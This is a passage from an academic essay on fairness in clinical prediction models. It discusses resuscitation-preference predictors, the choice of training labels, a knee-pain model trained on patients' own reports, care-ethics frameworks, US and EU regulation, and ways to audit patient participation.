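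All this assumes that the probabilities are right. If the model gives patients in B a 95% chance of refusing CPR, but only 80% of them would refuse, its predictions are too high. For every 100 of these patients, the system will advise against CPR for 20 who would want it, even though the predicted probability is well above the threshold.

### Two patients with the same chart

In Ahmad's third scenario, two patients are clinically alike, but one values making his own decisions and the other is guided by family or religious duty. Ahmad calls treating them similarly "moral erasure." As with the carer and the woman with the identical chart, individual fairness allows different treatment only if the similarity metric includes the difference between them. So Ahmad suggests recording patients' spiritual preferences and what they have said about comfort.

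That would help, but a deeper mismatch would remain. Individual fairness compares patients with one another, whereas substituted judgement compares the decision about a patient with what that patient would have wanted. If the hospital misjudges both men's wishes in the same way, it treats them alike but still wrongs each of them, which is a non-comparative injustice.

Like any strict cut-off, the 91% threshold also conflicts with individual fairness. To satisfy individual fairness, the hospital would have to decide partly by lottery, which would be hard to explain to a family.

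### Whose account supplies the label?

The threshold calculation starts from the probability that the patient would refuse CPR, so the developers need examples of people whose wishes they know. Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Up close and personal*, describes how a group in Zurich ran into difficulty at this point when it tried to design a resuscitation predictor. The group could train the model to predict

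- whether the patient had a DNR order;
- whether she would have wanted one;
- what she and her doctor would probably have agreed on after discussing it;
- whether staff would in fact attempt CPR;
- which decision would be best for her, given the likely outcomes.

Each label relies on somebody's account of the patient. A DNR order may record what a hurried doctor understood from a frightened woman without an interpreter. If the model learns from such orders, a prediction of 95% means that patients like her usually have a DNR order, whether or not they want one. The hospital could apply the 91% threshold exactly and still withhold CPR from people who want it. The calculation expresses non-maleficence well, but it depends on the labels being accurate.

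Even the patient's own wishes can supply more than one label. In reply to a critic, Earp and colleagues say that a predictor should aim at treatment consistent with the patient's deeper values, which may not be what she would have chosen. For example, doctors should not rule out intravenous drugs just because she used to refuse them out of a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide whether each refusal expressed her values or only fear. Her wishes may also have changed. Ahmad warns of a "frozen self" error, in which a system presents outdated values as current ones.

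Nobody can verify what a real incapacitated patient would want. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who dies cannot confirm the decision, and that one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. A hospital therefore lacks the data on true wishes that it would need to calculate the system's true positive rate in each group. It could test the system on competent people with hypothetical scenarios, as researchers do with surrogates, but those people's answers may change when they are ill.

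### Relatives misread patients too

Earp and colleagues reply to many objections by comparing the predictor with relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time and often find the decision very stressful. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss prototype, had argued that respect for a patient's autonomy depends on understanding her reasons, which takes "rich relational and narrative experience" of her. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives would predict better if they often had such understanding. They could also cite *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, which found that surrogates are poor at predicting both patients' life stories and their choices.

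A model trained on a patient's own words might therefore reflect her story more closely than her family's account does. It could search thousands of messages that no relative has read, and it could be the only source of personal information about a patient with no relatives. It could also give reasons for its predictions. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that his friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, and that John himself would never want to be kept alive like that. A narrativist would use this kind of evidence to test whether a decision fits John's life.

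But people write for particular readers. John may have been comforting his friend, and people's social media posts may show the life they want others to see. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a warning from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care, that digital traces do not automatically count as an expressed wish. These traces may conflict with the family's account or with what the patient's earlier statements came to mean. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* identifies five systematic distortions in language models that simulate individual people. The experiments with patients' messages showed that models can also misread an account because of how a person tells it.

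Some patients also leave much less writing than others. Starke and Jox warn that a personalized model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data. If a patient wrote little, the model would then present the majority's preferences as her own, which is most likely to harm patients with minority views. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve. That may be true for someone who left thousands of emails, but fine-tuning cannot add information that a patient never wrote down.

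The comparison with relatives also assumes that accuracy matters most. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about what is decided or who decides. A woman who has always told her daughter "you decide" has expressed a preference, but a model that predicts only whether she would want CPR cannot record it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using predictors. Those interviewed generally thought that surrogates should determine how the decision is made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

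Relatives' errors are a good reason not to treat their word as final, but they don't show that a model would do better. The Swiss prototype, which used survey answers, outperformed partners, but researchers have yet to show that a model trained on a patient's writings would outperform the people who know her. For now, such a model is more plausible as a source of evidence for relatives and doctors to discuss, which is also how Earp and colleagues envisage it. If the model found John's email, his son might reply that John later spent two years visiting a friend who could not speak, and came to think that such a life was worth living. The son might be mistaken or not ready to lose his father, so the doctors would have to ask him what John had said and when.

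## Proposals for bringing relationships and patients' accounts into fairness assessment

The doctors who ask John's son about the email are gathering evidence for one decision. Developers can also use patients' accounts much earlier, when they choose the label a model will learn to predict, and hospitals can use them later, when they judge whether the model has been fair.

### Training a model on patients' reports of pain

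Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Something outside the knee, such as stress or heavy work, may be adding to their pain, or the radiologists' scale may miss something inside the knee. Doctors developed this scale, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, in a white British population more than 50 years ago. It affects who qualifies for a knee replacement, and Stanford HAI reports that underserved patients more often receive risky opioid painkillers instead.

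In 2021 Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, rather than the grade a radiologist would give. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the data came from people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the model on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. The label was a pain score from a questionnaire about activities such as stretching the knee.

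In the test group, the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average than other patients, comparing only people with the same radiologist's grade would leave a gap of about 9 points, while comparing people with the same model score would leave just under 6. The model's share was 4.7 times as large as the radiologists', though the data were compatible with anything from 3.2 to 11.8 times. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education.

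Much of the improvement depended on who was in the training data. The researchers retrained the model without any Black patients and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included them. The models trained on the diverse sets were better every time at both predicting pain and explaining the gap.

This approach partly answers the objection about authority because, unlike the cost-based score, the model uses the patient's own account of her pain as its label. It goes only a short way towards what advocates of narrative medicine want, because a questionnaire can record that a patient's knee hurts without recording that she has stopped visiting her sister. The label may also be biased, since someone who has lived with pain for years, or who expects doctors not to believe her, might report less of it.

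Nobody knows exactly what the model detects in the X-rays. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health used the same collection of knee images to train models that "predicted" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models had learned subtle patterns unrelated to knees, a problem known as shortcut learning. If an X-ray carries traces of a patient's diet, it may also carry traces of her race or income. A pain model that picked up these traces could predict more pain for Black patients and so appear to explain the gap without finding anything wrong with their knees. A useful check would be to compare the two knees of the same patient, since her race, income and hospital are the same for both. If the model can tell which knee hurts more, it is probably detecting something in the knee.

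### When a model works better for disadvantaged patients

Pierson and colleagues acknowledged that their model might be biased against traditionally privileged groups, such as white men. Nobody has shown that it is, but Grote and Keeling assume this bias in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*. They use the example to illustrate their view that a hospital may use a model that violates parity criteria as long as doctors' final decisions are fair.

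In one example, a doctor correctly assesses pain from X-rays for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and the model's figures are the reverse. The doctor and the model could work together in several ways.

| Who decides | Correct for Black patients | Correct for white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70% | 90% |
| Model alone | 90% | 70% |
| Average of their two scores | 80% | 80% |
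| Model for Black patients, doctor for white patients | 90% | 90% |
| Doctor, deferring when she is unsure and the model is confident | 90% | 90% |

Averaging makes the groups equal, but white patients do worse than they would with the doctor alone. The 80% figure is also a guess, because the accuracy of an average depends on whether the doctor and the model make mistakes about the same patients.

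Assigning the model to Black patients and the doctor to white patients would, in theory, produce better results. Grote and Keeling reject this arrangement because Black patients could find it degrading to get a machine while white patients get a doctor. The doctor would also have no reason to confront her own prejudices.

They find the last arrangement less damaging, but it works only if the doctor is less confident when she is more likely to be wrong. That is doubtful here. The medical students and residents who believed falsehoods about Black people's bodies had no reason to feel unsure when they rated a Black patient's pain too low. A doctor like them would seldom defer to the model, and her Black patients would gain little from it.

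One remedy Grote and Keeling suggest is for the model to display a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that influenced its prediction, so that the doctor learns where to look. Another is for her to diagnose some Black patients herself under supervision, while the hospital tracks how patients fare afterwards.

Measuring final decisions is important because people do not apply predictions equally across groups. In Green and Chen's online experiment on criminal justice, participants who saw an algorithm's risk assessments tended to raise the estimated risk for Black defendants and lower it for white ones. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in health care, but if doctors behave the same way, even a model with equal error rates could lead to unequal treatment.

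Grote and Keeling still use parity to judge whether the final decisions are fair. They compare accuracy between groups and say that any of the usual parity measures will do. Because they assess the final decisions, they answer the objection that such criteria ignore what clinicians do with a prediction. But these measures only compare groups, so decisions that were equally bad for both would pass. They would object to that result on other grounds, because they also want hospitals to divide work between doctors and models in whatever way is best for patients' health and satisfaction.

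Grote and Keeling attach further conditions to using a model of this kind. The hospital should have evidence that the model suits its purpose, because if stress or heavy work is causing the extra pain, more surgery would do harm and the pain would probably return. The hospital should also check regularly that staff still use the model as intended, since a clinic trying to save money might gradually start assessing Black patients with the model alone. They recommend field trials, combined with ethnographic studies of how people use the model in practice, and want the groups most affected to take part in planning.

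### Wider ideas of fairness

Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, argue that research on medical algorithms equates fairness with the absence of bias and considers only how models distribute benefits. Their own account takes two principles from Rawls: social position should not determine people's real opportunities, and the inequalities that remain should not work against the worst off. It adds the philosopher Rainer Forst's "right to justification", which entitles people to demand reasons for how others treat them.

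All three parts rest on respect, which Giovanola and Tiribelli divide into equal respect for everyone and respect for each person as an individual with her own attachments and goals. This resembles Benhabib's distinction between generalized and concrete others. Unlike Beauchamp and Childress, Giovanola and Tiribelli make attention to particular people part of fairness.

Under Giovanola and Tiribelli's proposal, the extra-care programme would tell the disabled child's carer how it had classified her and why. She could reply that the hospital had overlooked her son, contest the result and ask for help. The model would use information such as age, sex and race to identify people who might need extra support, but would not assume that everyone in a group needs it. In their example, some older people need help with a programme's online application form, while others would resent the assumption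 that they do. Giovanola and Tiribelli also want policymakers to prohibit an algorithm when nobody can give reasons to a patient who asks for them.

The right to justification partly answers the objection about comparison, because a patient whose heart failure the score missed could demand an explanation even if the score had missed the same share of patients in every group. However, Giovanola and Tiribelli make a philosophical argument and do not test it on a working system. Their proposal also relies heavily on patients to speak up, and the 200 people in group B who have no diagnosis on file are unlikely to contest a score they have never heard of.

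A review of 213 publications on fairness in medical algorithms, with a search that ended in July 2021, takes up this problem. It concludes that accountability cannot depend on individual patients asserting their rights, because many of them are acutely ill or marginalized. Institutions should monitor models continuously instead. The review organizes fairness under three "pillars":

- Transparency means that people can understand a model and hold somebody responsible for it.
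- Impartiality covers where the data came from and how a hospital puts the model to use, as well as freedom from bias.
- Inclusion means that the data represent everyone and that patients and families have a say.

Most of the publications dealt with only one or two of these. Computer scientists concentrated on detecting bias, social scientists on transparency and accountability, and clinicians on putting models into practice.

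The reviewers apply the pillars to models that predict which psychiatric inpatients will become violent. In one study, only 23% of the patients rated as high risk became violent. The reviewers found no research on whether the other 77% came disproportionately from particular groups. The equalized odds criterion would help because it compares false positive rates across groups. Inclusion adds a different kind of evidence. For example, a patient's sister might explain that he shouts when staff wake him suddenly, and staff could then change how they wake him, whatever his risk score.

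The pillars can also conflict with one another or with patients' interests. Inclusion seems to call for more complete data, but young people without immigration papers may be safer if a system cannot identify them. Transparency can backfire too. Clinicians are prone to follow incorrect advice from a model, and the reviewers cite evidence that they are more prone to do so when shown which features led to the prediction.

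The reviewers see fairness as a continuing social and political process and deny that a model is simply fair or unfair. This is a reasonable account of how people should discuss a model, but ward staff still have to decide whether to switch it off. The three pillars do not specify how many false alarms, or how large a difference between groups, would justify doing so.

In *Clinical Algorithms, Racism, and “Fairness” in Healthcare*, El-Azab and Nong (2023) argue that the pursuit of fairness generally neglects how racism shapes people's health and does little to repair the harm. They use Melissa Creary's idea of "bounded justice", which she developed to guide work on health equity. It draws attention to the limits that existing injustice places on attempts to be fair. In clinical algorithms, these limits include racism in the data, race-based medical practices and medical device regulations.

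El-Azab and Nong want algorithms to serve as a "reparative technology". For example, a hospital that corrected a cost-based score could also search its old records for Black patients the score had passed over and offer them the help they should have had. The score would satisfy the equal opportunity criterion once it worked equally well for new patients, even if the hospital did nothing for the earlier ones. This proposal comes closest to Beauchamp and Childress's fair-opportunity rule because it takes into account why people are disadvantaged and what would offset the disadvantage. The hospital would still have to decide how far back to look and how much it owes each person.

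### Care as a requirement for developers

Some proposals change how people develop and use a model. One is JustEFAB (justice, equity, fairness and anti-bias), a guideline that McCradden and colleagues presented in 2023. It covers a model's life from design to use and draws on medical ethics, feminist philosophy of science and theories of justice. One stage is a silent trial, in which clinicians do not see the model's predictions about current patients. A hospital can then look for unequal errors before they affect care. A hospital cannot learn from a silent trial how clinicians will respond to the predictions, so the guideline also includes an evaluation in clinical use.

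Morpurgo and Occhipinti (2023), in *Let the AI assisted medicine remain human*, join principlism with care ethics more directly. They developed ETHAI, a model for ethical decisions, for a European project on brain disorders such as epilepsy and dementia. It is meant to guide both the clinicians who use the project's diagnostic system and the engineers who build it. The first version used the four principles. They added care as a principle, equal to the others or even dominant, after discussions with the project's medical partners. They worried that a system could satisfy the original four and still neglect a patient's need for somebody to pay attention to her.

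Following Tronto and Gilligan, one proposal divides care into caring about, caring for, care giving and care receiving. In the extra-care programme, this might mean noticing that the carer keeps missing appointments, assigning someone to find out why, arranging for someone to look after her son, and asking her whether the arrangement works.

Asking about care receiving could improve fairness assessment. If a hospital asked selected patients whether they had received help they could use, it would find out about the nurse who left the carer a message and never phoned again. It could also compare answers between groups, so this part of care ethics is compatible with statistical checks.

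Morpurgo and Occhipinti planned to apply two versions of ETHAI to the same cases, one with the principle of care and one without, to see whether they led to different decisions. They had no results when the paper appeared. A difference would show that adding care changes decisions, but to show that it improves them, the researchers would need an independent measure of which decisions were better, such as how patients fared or whether they felt that staff had listened to them. They would also have to include patients whom nobody on the staff knew, because a dominant principle of care could favour the patients a doctor is already seeing.

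In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026) asked experts how developers should use information from patients themselves. Patient-reported outcomes are people's own answers about their pain, fatigue, quality of life and similar matters. Digital biomarkers are measurements from devices such as phones and watches, often taken without any effort from the patient.

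Patients' accounts can conflict with data from wearable devices. A watch might record that a man walked 6,000 steps on a day when he reports being exhausted. A model trained mainly on the watch data would classify him as healthy, although he may have walked only because he had to collect his grandchildren from school. Developers who collect both kinds of data therefore still have to decide which to believe when they conflict.

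Seringa and colleagues drew up recommendations from published research and organized them under the four principles, together with transparency and accountability. They then surveyed the experts in two rounds. Of 35 people invited, 23 completed the first round, and four more joined for the second. The researchers accepted a recommendation if at least 80% of participants agreed with it, and 55 recommendations passed. These include repeated checks on a model's performance, human oversight, involving a diverse range of people to reduce bias, and "dynamic" consent, which lets patients change their minds about how others use their data.

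The results give hospitals a useful list of safeguards they might otherwise forget. But agreement among 27 experts, mostly from Southern Europe, is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Agreeing that developers should involve diverse people is also much easier than agreeing on what to do when those people want different things.

### What the law requires

The main American and European rules leave hospitals and developers to choose their own measures of fairness. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers "patient care decision support tools". It requires hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that these tools lead to discrimination. The rule as issued does not require equal opportunity,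 individual fairness or any other fairness criterion.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against those biases. It does not prescribe a fairness criterion.

This allows a model like the one Grote and Keeling defend, since neither text requires equal error rates. It also lets a hospital concentrate on the measure that makes its model look best. Neither text requires developers to train models on patients' own reports, and a hospital would not violate either one merely by never asking a patient about her circumstances.

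### Participation that changes nothing

An outsider with the right data can recalculate a detection rate, but it is much harder to check whether a hospital took patients' views seriously. A hospital could invite twelve patients to discuss its extra-care score, leave the score unchanged, and still truthfully report that it consulted patients. A developer who prefers statistical criteria could reasonably argue that even a limited measure is better than such a consultation.

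Defenders of participation can rightly answer that companies such as Pymetrics also put on a show of statistical fairness, and that a hospital can close a gap between groups by making results worse for the better-off group. But this only shows that both kinds of evidence need checking.

Hospitals can publish evidence of patients' participation for others to inspect. Before meeting with patients, a hospital could publish the label, the groups it compares and the threshold. Afterwards, it could publish what the patients asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. If patients said the score overlooked people who care for others, anyone could check whether the hospital had started to record caregiving. The knee study did something similar, because it used patients' answers as the label and other researchers can use its data to test the result.

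A hospital can also record how patients use their right to justification. Suppose that 200 people in group A and 400 in group B need the extra care. In one year, patients in A ask the hospital to review 60 of its decisions, patients in B ask it to review 10, and the hospital changes half of the decisions in each group. The equal success rates suggest that it treats the complaints it receives fairly, but relative to the number of people in need, patients in B ask for reviews only one-twelfth as often. The hospital should find out whether they know that they can ask, and whether anyone on the staff speaks their language.

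These records cannot show that a nurse was attentive or that a patient felt understood. Care ethicists might worry that staff will start to focus on completing the record, asking each patient a required question about her family without waiting for the answer. A hospital could reduce this risk by having an independent interviewer ask a sample of patients what happened when they spoke to staff.

Choosing whom to interview is harder. People who join advisory panels usually have some free time, can get to the hospital and trust it enough to come. The carer may have nobody to look after her son during the meeting, and the people in group B who rarely see a doctor will not be on the hospital's mailing list. To hear from them, the hospital would have to pay people to find them and pay for childcare.
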